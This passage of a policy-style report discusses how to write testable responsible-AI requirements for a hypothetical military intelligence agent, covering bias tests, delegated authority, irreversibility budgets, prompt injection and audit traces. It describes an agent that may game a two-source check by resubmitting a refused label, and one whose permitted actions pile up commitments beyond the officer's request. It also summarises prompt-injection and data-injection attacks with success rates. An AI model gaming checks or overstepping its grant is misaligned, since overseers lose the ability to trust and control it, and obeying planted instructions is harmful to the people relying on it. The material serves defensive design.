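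According to CDAO, teams must also consider whether every requirement, concern and mitigation has a suitable method of assessment and "benchmarks of success and failure". This is probably the toolkit's most useful question for a programme office, because a requirement such as "the agent shall be transparent" clearly fails it. But teams have to supply the benchmarks themselves, and CDAO notes that the department's companion guide on risk is not a source of go/no-go criteria. A project could therefore complete the whole exercise without setting any threshold that would stop it. Some US projects have had no requirements that matched the principles.

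The toolkit has since become easier to use. Johnson (2025), the head of responsible AI at CDAO, presented a "rapid deployment" version with only the most essential questions, and filters for the user's role. Johnson also described a mapping to other standards, including MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard for system safety. The mapping may matter more than the shorter version, because a team that already produces safety evidence can reuse some of it for the ethics requirements. There is little public evidence on whether projects that use the toolkit have better requirements.

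Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* grew out of a workshop and divides the subject into five facets (responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability) and 20 topics. It includes three tools. A checklist describes the military context, the decisions the AI supports and how people work with it. A risk matrix assigns each ethical risk an action, a timeline and a responsible person. For riskier projects, the contractor also writes a legal and ethical assurance plan.

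*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) reports the first formal trial of the method. The team applied it to an imagined command system based on Allied IMPACT, a research prototype that let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise. The trial was small, taking the equivalent of one person working full time for three months, and it used parts of the checklist but neither of the other tools. It was also not independent, because Devitt was the method's lead author.

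Still, the trial revealed problems that a performance test would miss. An operator of such a system picks from a menu of ready-made tasks, or "plays", such as searching an area. Gaetjens and colleagues asked whether an operator who saw a better option that was not on the menu is accountable for a bad outcome. They recommended that Australia's defence department work out who is accountable for decisions made by or with AI, train people accordingly and set a policy on data. They also found that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the best one for a person making a decision with it.

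The trial found the method comprehensive but hard to use. It has too many topics for a small team, so the trial report proposed rating each topic from 1 to 3 for risk and starting with the 3s. The report also recommended a glossary, worked examples for the tools and a clearer link between the facets and the tools. The findings for developers were questions and observations. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the method finds ethical risks, but it stopped short of writing requirements and testing a system against them.

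A newer approach concentrates on step 2. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, proposes the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework. Meerveld and Lindelauf, who co-authored the framework, explain it in the policy note *Context is Everything* (2025). A user classifies an operation by domain (land, sea, air, space or cyberspace), type of activity (five types) and level of conflict (three levels, from peace to high-intensity war). This gives 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 contexts, and the same principle can require different things in each.

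Meerveld and Lindelauf use transparency as their main example. An underwater vehicle works with noisy data and may have seconds to avoid a mine, so its operator needs confidence levels and quick explanations. Satellite operators often have hours or days to avoid a collision, which leaves time for detailed audits before and after. They also discuss autonomous agents that defend computer networks. People cannot oversee every action these agents take, so accountability has to depend more on designing the agents to be predictable, explainable and traceable.

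These are sketches of cases, not trials, and the framework identifies a context without stating requirements. The river-crossing agent is also hard to place in a single context because it works on land and in the air through software, and its file is a support product that might lead to an attack. Meerveld and Lindelauf allow users to combine contexts for such cases. A bigger limitation for agents is that the three dimensions describe only the operation, not the system. A classifier that labels pictures of the crossing and an agent that sends drones there would be assigned the same context, though the agent needs many more requirements.

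The number of requirements should depend on the risk. Blanchard and colleagues contrast software that orders uniforms with AI in weapons. Street and Bjelogrlic, who write from the developers' side, propose a framework that matches tests and checks to the risks of each AI product. For the river-crossing agent, it makes sense to start with the map edits and drone movements, because they affect other units immediately.

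### Five choices that come before the requirements

Two offices that follow the same procedure in good faith could still write different requirements if they made different choices beforehand. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the AI governance literature and identified five such choices, which they argue defence organisations have largely skipped.

The office has to decide how to divide the system's life cycle into stages, with someone applying the principles again at each one. If there are too few stages, the team misses risks. For example, if the last stage is deployment, nobody has to check the agent again when the supplier replaces its language model. But too many stages make the guidance unwieldy and soon out of date.

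Choosing stakeholders also means deciding how they take part. The office could consult the people the agent affects and then do the ethical analysis itself, or let them help reach the conclusions. It can easily include drone crews and company commanders, but not the civilians who drive over the crossing, and secrecy limits what any outsider can learn. Blanchard and colleagues also ask whether each substantial upgrade calls for a new consultation, which for an agent could mean several a year.

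The office decides what an audit examines, what it measures and who carries it out. Internal auditors usually know the system better, but people have less reason to trust an organisation that audits itself. Quantitative measures work well for performance and robustness, but much less well for a principle such as fairness, whose meaning varies with context. A team can also end up working towards the measure instead of the principle.

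Transparency mechanisms can cover the product, including its data and algorithms, or the process behind it, such as who decided what and why. Blanchard and colleagues associate traceability with the process. An office buying an agent also needs a record of what the agent did on a given task, which neither kind of transparency clearly includes.

The choice of accountability goals may change the requirements most. Blanchard and colleagues list four possible goals: compliance with a standard, reporting conduct so that others can challenge it, oversight of the evidence, and enforcement of consequences. Suppose the office needs a requirement for the "confirmed" label that the agent put on the map at call 15. If the goal is compliance, it might write, "The agent shall not write 'confirmed' without two independent sources less than an hour old." A tester can check this before delivery. If the goal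 is reporting, the requirement might be, "An investigator shall be able to list the sources behind any label within 30 minutes." Checking this takes stored records and an exercise with real investigators.

An agent could follow the two-source rule but keep no record of the sources, or keep excellent records of labels it should not have written. Blanchard and colleagues leave the choice of requirement to each organisation. The office should probably write both requirements for map labels, because other units may act on a label within minutes and an inquiry may need to reconstruct it months later.

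### Bias in what the agent looks for

The equitable principle is about unintended bias, but some of an agent's preferences are deliberate. An agent that looks for military vehicles should treat a tank differently from an ambulance, and it should usually prefer this morning's picture to last week's. The office should write down the intended preferences, because a tester can't identify the unintended ones without that list.

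Most work on bias deals with training data. The ATRACT team collected images of men and women with a wide range of ages and skin tones, so that its drone would be less likely to overlook some casualties. It also keeps records of where the data came from, in case later tests reveal biased recommendations. The river-crossing agent needs similar care if one of its tools is a vehicle classifier. A classifier trained on few pictures of local farm trucks might well mistake them for army trucks.

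But an agent also decides what to search for, and its choices can skew the result even if every database and model is sound. The patrol reported "military vehicles". If the agent searches for those words, it will mostly find reports whose writers had already reached the same conclusion, and it might miss a record of farm traffic at the crossing filed under "civilian movement" in another database. In the example, the agent marks six vehicles as "probable" at call 10 and doesn't search for civilian traffic until call 13, when its input already includes its own label.

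Other skews are harder to notice. Patrols write more reports about the roads they use, so a large number of reports from an area may only mean that it has many patrols. The agent may read only the first ten results, or search only in English when the best witness statements are in another language. Two older reports might repeat the same sighting but look like separate confirmations. Most of the new evidence the agent gathers with drones is about vehicles it already suspects, which adds to the skew. The people harmed are likely to be civilians whose ordinary traffic resembles military movement.

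A tester has to vary the starting conditions and watch the agent's searches, because checking whether the databases are representative would not reveal any of this. One test is to run the same scene twice, with a patrol report of "military vehicles" in one run and "vehicles" in the other, and see whether the final label changes. Another is to plant a record suggesting the vehicles are civilian in a database the agent can reach but does not have to search, then count how often the agent finds it.

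An agent could meet a requirement to "search for contrary evidence" with one cursory search. Requiring it to find contrary evidence that testers have planted is better, though the testers would have to keep changing where they plant it. Otherwise a supplier could tune the agent to the test.

### Good and bad requirements for the river-crossing agent

The figures below are illustrative. In a real programme, the commander who bears the risk should help set them, because deciding what rate of false "confirmed" labels to tolerate is as much a value judgment as a technical one.

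| Principle | Bad requirement | Better requirement | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | A human shall remain responsible for the agent. | The agent shall not start a task until a named officer on duty has accepted responsibility for it. | Attempts to start with no name, or with an officer who is off duty; all must fail | Head of the intelligence cell |
| Equitable | The agent shall be free of bias. | Where a reachable database holds a record suggesting that the vehicles are civilian, the file shall cite it in at least 95 of 100 test cases. | Test cases with planted records, in varied places and languages | Test lead before delivery; head of the intelligence cell afterwards |
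| Traceable | The agent's decisions shall be transparent. | Using stored records alone, an investigator shall be able to list the sources behind any map label within 30 minutes. | Timed exercise with investigators who did not see the task | Records manager |
| Reliable | The agent shall be 95 percent accurate. | In 200 test cases with civilian vehicles, including cases with old imagery and tree cover, the agent shall write "confirmed" in no more than two. | Scored test cases with known answers | Test lead |
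| Governable | An operator shall be able to switch the agent off. | Within two minutes of a stop order, a named person shall control every drone the agent moved, and every label it wrote shall read "under review". | Stop orders at random points in simulated tasks | Operations officer |

The bad requirements fail for different reasons. The ones for the responsible, equitable and traceable principles mostly restate those principles. The one for reliability includes a number but does not specify what the agent must be accurate about or under what conditions. The one for governability is easy to test, but an agent could pass with all its earlier actions still in effect. An office that only checks whether its requirements are measurable would approve it.

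Even the better requirements can be misleading on their own. An agent that never wrote "confirmed" would get a perfect score on the reliability test but be useless. The office also needs a requirement for how often the agent confirms vehicles that really are military.

### When the agent changes after the test

Requirements are usually written for a fixed product, such as a radio, whose test results from March still apply when the army receives it in June. An agent's behaviour can change after testing because it depends on the agent's model, standing instructions, memory and tools, and different people can change each of these. The supplier may update the model, a staff officer may add a line to the instructions after a complaint, and another office may alter how a database ranks its results, perhaps without knowing that the agent uses it. The memory can change after every task, so an agent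 that has noted "reports from this patrol are reliable" may search less carefully the next day.

Test results therefore apply to a particular configuration of the agent. The office should store the version of each part with the results and specify which changes make the evidence for each requirement out of date. Lee and colleagues recommend something similar for ATRACT, where the team would record for each version what it tested, who did the testing, which criteria they used and what had changed.

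How much of the test evidence still applies after a change depends on how the agent meets the requirement. Ordinary software around the model can refuse to start a task without a named officer, and that check still works when the model is replaced. Finding the planted civilian record depends on the model's judgment, so the tester has to run those cases again. This is a good reason to enforce requirements in ordinary software wherever possible. Memory is harder to handle because it can change with every task, and nobody can repeat the tests that often. The office could clear the memory between tasks, which would make the agent somewhat less useful, or test the agent with a range of realistic memories, including bad ones.

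### When the principles conflict

The traceable principle is a reason to keep full records of what the agent read and did. But the agent reads from several intelligence databases, so a full record would combine extracts from all of them. That record could be more sensitive than any one of the databases, and few people would have clearance to read it. The supplier's engineers might not have access, even though they may be best placed to explain a fault.

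One compromise is to store a reference to each intelligence report instead of its text, so that investigators see only what their clearance allows. This works only if the databases keep the reports unchanged for as long as an inquiry might need them. Blanchard and colleagues accept that secrecy will sometimes prevent disclosure, but suggest that an organisation can still disclose the criteria it used to balance the two.

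Other conflicts involve time and attention. Searching for evidence that the vehicles are civilian makes the agent fairer but slower, and the vehicles may leave before it finishes. Gaetjens and colleagues describe a similar problem with operators under pressure. Showing them less information may improve their performance, but it also makes it less clear that they should be held responsible for a decision they made without all the information.

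The principles have no order of priority, so someone has to settle conflicts between them case by case. CDAO includes trade-offs among the things that need an assessment method and benchmarks, which suggests treating each decision as a requirement too. For the extra search, the requirement might read, "The search for civilian traffic shall add no more than three minutes, and if the agent cuts it short, the file shall state this." The requirement's owner should have authority over both sides of the trade-off. For the river-crossing agent, that is more likely to be the commander than the supplier or the test lead.

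## Limiting what the agent may do

Limits on what the agent can do are the simplest requirements to enforce in ordinary software. The river-crossing agent's drone tool might be able to move any surveillance drone in the area, while the headquarters wants the agent to move only a few of them, near the crossing, for the next hour.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, distinguishes the tools an agent can call from the actions it has authority to take. It uses "grant" for the part of a person's authority that an agent receives for a task, under stated conditions. A good grant follows the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that each user or program should have only the authority its task needs.

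### Whose authority the agent uses

If an agent logs in to a headquarters' systems as the officer who uses it, the drone system would record that the officer diverted the drone at call 6, and nobody could tell from the record whether a person had done so. This is the quickest way to connect an agent, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls it impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead. The agent presents a token, a digital pass that other software can check, which names both the agent and the officer who gave it authority. Under the definition in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), the receiving system should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that it has permission for the specific action.

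If the agent and the officer have separate identities, the drone system can apply stricter rules to the agent, and an administrator can cancel the agent's token without locking the officer out. The agent should never have more authority than the officer it works for. If only the operations officer may take drones off the supply road, an agent working for an intelligence officer should not be able to either.

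Standards in this area are unfinished. NIST, the US standards institute, opened the subject for comment in February with a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference talk about the next steps.

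Authority should also shrink when one agent hands work to another. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes giving the second agent only those permissions that the first agent holds and the second agent's role requires. Prohibitions accumulate with each handoff, and no agent can remove one. A sub-agent that only reads imagery would get no messaging tool, even if the agent that called it has one.

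### A grant for the river-crossing agent

Suppose the duty intelligence officer gives the agent a grant that lasts 60 minutes (an invented figure) but ends early if the agent submits its file.

| Tool | What the agent may do | Permitted inputs | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | Read records | Six named databases; places within 20 km of the crossing | No writing or deleting |
| Drone re-tasking | Move one drone per call | Drones on the headquarters' list of available drones; points within 20 km of the crossing | Each new task lasts at most 30 minutes, then the drone returns to its old one |
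| Shared map | Add marks and change its own | Labels from a fixed list; "confirmed" only with the reference numbers of two sources less than an hour old | Marks lapse after two hours unless an officer renews them |
| Messages | Send a target file | Targeting staff only | One message per task |

The expiry times help if the agent fails halfway, because the drone goes back to its road even if nobody has noticed the failure. The checks have to run in software outside the model because, as Muruaga points out, a model can ignore a standing instruction such as "always ask before deleting".

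The system that carries out the action must also receive the limits. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one colleague, while the system issues a credential that gives the agent general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly but would deliver any message to anyone. The last row of the table would be just as useless if the messaging system received only a general permission to send.

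Lost connections cause a different problem. If the agent orders a drone to move and gets no reply, the drone may have moved anyway. Ordinary software would repeat the same order, which the drone system could recognise as a duplicate, but an agent may change its plan and order a different drone. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the first order and counting it against the limit until the drone system confirms what happened.

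The authority a task needs depends on the agent's plan. The agent needs a drone at call 6 only because it chose to get fresh pictures that way. If another database held a satellite picture from that morning, searching that database would be enough. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to look first for an adequate plan that uses the authority they already have, and to ask for more only if they find none.

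### When permitted calls add up

All 20 calls in the example could pass the checks in the table if the drone over the supply road is on the list. But software that checks each call separately cannot detect the combined effect of the calls.

An agent can leak information by combining actions that are each permitted. Suppose one of the older reports came from an informant in a village by the river, and the agent is allowed to read the report and add marks to the map. If the mark at call 10 includes the time and viewpoint of the informant's sighting, every unit that uses the map could work out where the informant was standing. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes how a leak can also involve two agents, where one reads from a sensitive source and a later one writes related details somewhere else.

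Muruaga proposes a list of prohibited combinations of actions, which software checks against everything the agent has already done in the session. After reading a confidential document, for example, the agent can no longer send an outside message. Muruaga tested this by inserting an attacker's tool call right after the first legitimate one, so that the result didn't depend on the model's own resistance. In AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100 percent to zero in all four task areas. The agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks, by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points depending on the setting. The guarantee holds only if the list is complete and the software decides on one request at a time. Completeness is the harder condition for a headquarters to meet, because someone has to anticipate combinations such as reading an informant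 report and then marking a map.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) includes a broader rule that takes less foresight: no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send or change things outside. Any of these the agent has had counts until the session ends, and sub-agents inherit the record. The river-crossing agent holds intelligence and edits a shared map, so it would break this rule as soon as it read a captured document or a social media post. The headquarters would have to split the job between sessions and control what passes from one to the next.

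Calls can also add up to a commitment without leaking anything. By call 19 the agent has moved drones four times, told every unit in the area that four vehicles are confirmed, and marked where two more are probably going. A company commander may have sent a platoon to block that route. The officer only asked for a check and a file, but by the time the targeting staff open the file, the headquarters has begun to act as if the target were real, which makes it more awkward to reject. A list of forbidden pairs would not help because the problem is the number of small commitments.

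### Sahoo's irreversibility budget

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a limit on this kind of build-up, as one part of a larger framework for keeping military agents under human control. Each tool call *a* has a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting a weapons release authorisation scores 1. The score reflects how far someone can reverse the change, how much it affects and how urgent the reversal would be. The agent keeps a running total of the calls it has carried out:

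I_C(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(a_t)

The commander sets a budget, I_B, for the mission. When I_C(t) reaches I_B, the agent must pause and ask a person to authorise it again.

Suppose the budget is 2.0, and a search scores 0, a drone re-tasking 0.2, a map edit 0.3 and the message to the targeting staff 0.8. The table leaves out the 12 searches because they add nothing to the total.

| Call | Action | Score | Running total |
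|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Diverts a drone from the supply road | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | Moves a second drone | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | Marks six vehicles "probable" | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 14 | Sends a drone after two vehicles | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 15 | Relabels four vehicles "confirmed" | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 17 | Brings the drone back | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 19 | Adds a likely route | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | Sends the file | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Read literally, Sahoo's rule pauses the agent too late. The total after call 19 is 1.7, which is under the budget, so the agent sends the message. The total then reaches 2.5 and the agent pauses, but the file has already been delivered. To prevent this, the software has to add the next call's score to the total before the call runs, and hold the call if I_C(t − 1) + ι(a_t) ≥ I_B. The agent would then stop at 1.7 with the file unsent. Sahoo does require agents to show their planned calls and the projected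 total, so an attentive commander might foresee the problem. But a plan made at call 5 could hardly have accounted for two vehicles driving away.

Even with the earlier check, the budget stops only the message. The agent can still write "confirmed" at call 15. That label could do more harm than the file, because the file goes to people whose job is to question it. A budget guards against actions whose effects add up slowly, so an action that is serious by itself still needs its own rule.

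### Who sets the scores, and whether they add

In Sahoo's scheme, the commander sets the budget, but developers classify the actions, procurement agencies verify the classifications, and national regulators set standards for the method. The commander therefore sets a limit in units that others have defined. With the scores above, a budget of 2.0 allows nine drone movements, six map edits or two messages, and a commander would need to know that before choosing a budget.

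People may well disagree about the scores. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. Their classes differed from those implied by the tools' built-in labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Sufi then rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and only 75 matched the original class. There is no agreed set of right answers, so neither figure is an error rate, and an AI-assisted review by a co-author is weak evidence. Still, a continuous scale for military actions would probably cause at least as much disagreement as five classes for ordinary software.

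Waghmare and Sufi's test for exact restoration explains some of the difficulty. It requires that someone has recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent can restore it without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A map label arguably fails the last condition once another unit has read it. Restoring can also do harm. In their file experiments, putting back a saved copy erased someone else's later work, and restoring an old version of the shared map would erase marks other units had added since. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) offers scorers a more practical test of whether later actions can reverse the original one at an acceptable cost, even if things go badly.

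Adding the scores is also a simplification. Each drone movement adds 0.2, although removing one of three drones from a road only reduces the watch, while removing the last ends it. Even bringing a drone back, at call 17, adds 0.2. One mistake can also affect several actions. If the vehicles are farm trucks, for example, the map edits and the file are all wrong.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) takes up this objection to Sahoo's proposal and argues that a plain sum suits a few well-supervised agents better than a large fleet. Its evidence is a simulation of 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, for an owner who could tolerate $250,000 of exposure in total. A price alert prompted them all to try to buy at once. With only individual limits, the agents exceeded the owner's tolerance in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times that amount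 on average. With 1,000 agents, they reached 48 times the owner's tolerance. The agents never exceeded it under a shared budget that deducted each order's likely unrecoverable loss before the order went through. But when the price alert also made losses harder to recover, they exceeded it in 59 percent of runs, because the deductions still assumed normal recovery.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also found that halving the charges led to overspending in 32 percent of runs, with no warning, while charges that were too high only slowed the agents down. Scorers who are unsure should therefore choose the higher score.

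Purchases can all be measured in money, but lost surveillance and misled units have no common measure. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow for separate budgets where losses are this different. The headquarters might do better with one limit on the minutes drones spend away from their assigned tasks and another on map marks. A commander could understand both limits without knowing anything about the scores.

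### When several agents share a budget

Sahoo gives a group of agents a collective budget and counts the sum of their scores against it. In Sahoo's scenario, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. Each has a budget of 5.0, and the group has a budget of 25.0, so the group must stop well before all eight have used up their individual budgets.

When agents share a budget, two of them could both see 0.5 remaining and both use it. Zhou and Zhang solve this by checking the balance and reserving the amount in one indivisible step. *Concordat* (2026), a design for agent software, avoids the problem by splitting the budget. An agent that hands over work also hands over part of its allowance and can no longer use that part.

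A shared budget can also run out when agents still need it. One busy agent could leave the others unable to report anything, and an enemy who understood the scheme might stage small incidents to use up the budget. Smaller budgets within the shared one help. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, these smaller budgets raised the throughput of agents working alongside a rogue group from 48 to 89 percent.

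Someone may also create the common trigger deliberately. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed recorded test runs in which many agents encountered the same planted instruction while doing different tasks. On average, the instruction led to the same outside action in 84 percent of them.

### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in material that an agent will read, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives its orders and the material it has fetched as one body of text, without a reliable boundary between them. A captured document or a public post found in a search could contain such text.

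The officer may see nothing unusual when an agent misbehaves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which entrants had to make an agent misbehave without leaving any sign of it in the final answer. The 464 entrants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. All the models were vulnerable, and between 0.5 and 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

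Developers have since made their models much more resistant to prompt injection. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for the previous model. However, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into a chat better than those that arrived through tools and outside content. This difference matters for agents because they read most of their material through tools.

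The results also depend on the strength of the attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used teams of AI agents to search for text that would make a model call an unrelated tool. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted the attacks in 66 of 100 scenarios. Three models with downloadable weights resisted them in one scenario each. The attackers had up to 320 tries per scenario, and the team had switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. An enemy outside a classified network would not get that many tries with feedback, but if the force used a downloadable model, the enemy could practise on a private copy.

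### Designs that assume the model can be fooled

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that hardening the model is probably not enough. The alternative is to limit what a fooled model can do. Permissions already help with this, because planted text cannot make an agent use authority it does not have. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, go further. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow it to varying degrees, all at some cost in flexibility. Three of them show the range:

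- *Fixed menu.* The agent turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. Planted text in the results cannot reach it, but it cannot investigate anything either.
- *Plan first.* The agent lists its tool calls before it reads anything, and software holds it to the list. Planted text cannot add a call. But the river-crossing agent could not have followed the two vehicles, which it only learned about from new pictures. Planted text could also still change the contents of the file, since the plan only fixes that the agent will send one.
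- *Separate reader.* One model reads untrusted material but has no tools, while another has tools but never sees the material. The reader returns only restricted answers, such as a number or a vehicle type from a list. This would suit the searches at calls 11 to 13, though a caveat such as "seen through trees" might have no place in the form.

Test results for defences outside the model are mixed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a permission policy. With Progent in place, standard attacks succeeded 4.2 percent of the time on average, and attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. Without Progent, 58 percent of attacks succeeded in a workplace messaging application. But Progent also reduced the agent's success rate on its own tasks in that application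 from 47.5 to 20.8 percent, and runs needed about 15 times as many model calls. The experiment used one weak attack on one weak model, so the low attack success rates may be due as much to the weak attack as to the defence.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports that adapted versions of Progent and a similar system showed no clear benefit for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Part of the reason may be that a command line can do almost anything, so an agent allowed to use one is barely restricted. If so, the result is a reason to give agents narrow tools, like the four in the river-crossing grant.

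How specific the officer's instruction is also matters. In the banking tasks of *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended model succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user had left the choice of action open, and 13.9 percent when the user had specified the task fully. "Confirm the report and prepare a file" leaves nearly every choice to the agent. If the officer also names the databases and drones to use, planted text can influence fewer of those choices.

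Many of these defences depend on labelling sources as trusted or untrusted. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that an insider or a mislabelled source gets around them. A planted rule can also get around them if the agent stores it as a note and later reads it back as trusted guidance. The headquarters could reduce this risk by keeping the original source's label on every note.

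Planted data is harder to stop than planted instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested defences that had cut the success of planted instructions to below 1 percent. Planted data that posed as trusted information, such as the name of a message's sender, still misled agents up to 50 percent of the time. This is close to ordinary military deception. An enemy could make a false report look as if it came from a friendly patrol without giving the agent any instructions, and every call the agent makes in response could be within its grant. The two-source rule for "confirmed" would therefore help only if ordinary software takes each report's origin from the database's own records, without relying on the model's reading of the text.

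## Recording the action chain so that it can be traced

If a false report gets past these defences, someone will later have to work out which report it was and what the agent did with it. The U.S. Department of Defense's traceable principle, as worded in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, does not clearly require a record of this. Paperwork finished before the agent's first task could be enough to satisfy it.

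The Defense Innovation Board came closer to tracing an agent's actions in the document behind the principles. For systems in service, it suggested logging who has access and with what authority, recording what people use a system for, and reviewing each deployment afterward. It also suggested automatically probing systems with hypothetical cases. The principle includes none of these suggestions, and only the reviews would cover an agent's actions on a given task.

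*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes a first phase of accountability in which someone gives an account of what happened. Anyone who may have to give this account must decide beforehand what information to keep. For the river-crossing agent, the programme office makes this decision when it specifies the trace, the linked record of one action chain from the instruction to the last effect.

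### What a trace contains

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes software that records eight things about each action: what the model proposed, the rules that software checked it against, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, what the agent had read, which software versions were in use, and who delegated the work. The table lists these for call 15, when the agent relabelled four vehicles "confirmed", and adds the instruction and the responsible officer. The reference numbers and times are invented.

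| Field | Entry for call 15 | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and grant | "Confirm the report and prepare a file"; a 60-minute grant | Whether the action was part of the task |
| Person responsible | The duty intelligence officer, by name | Whom to ask first |
| Versions | Model, standing instructions, tools and memory | Whether this was the configuration that testers had approved |
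| Material read | Everything in the model's input, with reference numbers | What the agent had to go on |
| Proposed call | Change mark M-1 to four vehicles, "confirmed", citing P-1 and V-1 | What the model asked for |
| Checks, approvals and refusals | Two-source check passed; no approval needed | Whether a rule or a person could have stopped it |
| Executed call and result | The map software accepted the change at 10:26 | Whether the call that ran matched the request |
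| Effects | M-1 now reads "confirmed"; list of units that opened it | Who may have acted on the label |

The proposed and executed calls need separate fields because the software between the model and the tool can change a request. For example, it can shorten a 45-minute drone task to the 30 minutes that the grant allows.

Recording refused calls helps investigators interpret the calls that follow, though refusals are easy to leave out because they change nothing. Suppose an agent proposes the label "confirmed" with one source, the software refuses, and the agent resubmits the label seconds later with a second reference number. The agent may have been trying to satisfy the check rather than find better evidence, but if the refusal wasn't recorded, an investigator would see only a label with two sources.

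### Linking the steps

The drone system, the shared map, the databases and the agent's own software each keep a log. An investigator can combine the logs only if they share identifiers. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a trace-id, which stays the same for the whole chain, and a parent-id, which identifies the request that led to the current one. If the river-crossing agent hands its picture searches to a second agent, that agent's requests carry the original trace-id and a parent-id that identifies the handoff request. The investigator collects every record with the same trace-id and uses the parent-ids to arrange the records in a tree.

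The identifiers also have to reach the tools. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, now has an agreed place for them in the metadata of each tool call.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises the data that software emits about its own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's version, the data source, the model that the software requested and the model that generated the response. The last two can differ when a vendor routes requests between models.

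The default settings record too little for an office that wants an audit record. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should record a tool's name, but recording its inputs and results is optional. By default, software does not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are often large and sensitive. An investigator would therefore learn that the agent used the map tool at 10:26 but not that it wrote "confirmed". For sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends the compromise described earlier, which puts only a reference in the trace.

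The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June and had made no official release by 21 August, so a contract should name a dated copy. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the conventions identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it or under what limits. The office therefore has to add its own fields for the officer's name and the grant of authority.

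Commercial operators often save money by recording only a sample of requests. W3C warns that recording a subset breaks traces, so the headquarters should record every call.

Even a complete tree omits some dependencies, because each call has only one parent but may depend on several earlier calls. Call 15, for example, relied on reports from calls 1 and 11 and changed a mark that the agent had made at call 10. Standards for data provenance, the history of where data came from, can record these connections. The main standard, W3C PROV, links data to the activities that produced or used it and to the people or software responsible.

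Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend PROV in *PROV-AGENT* so that each tool call links to the model run behind it, and each run links to its prompt and response. They applied it to a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's decision about one layer affects its decision about the next and an error can spread through thousands of layers. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. But a river-crossing inquiry, like the printing project, would need to trace a bad result back to its origin and a bad report forward to everything it affected.

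According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), PROV can record that a claim used a piece of evidence, but it has no direct way to record whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim, so someone has to compare the two. This limitation matters for intelligence work.

### Reconstructing how the wrong vehicles entered the file

Suppose a patrol later finds that the four vehicles in the file are farm trucks, and that the two that drove away were army trucks. A shortened trace might look like this:

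| Call | Time | Request | What the model received | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Find the patrol's report | P-1, from 09:40: "military vehicles near the crossing" | None |
| 6 | 10:04 | Move drone D-1 to the crossing | Accepted | Supply road unwatched |
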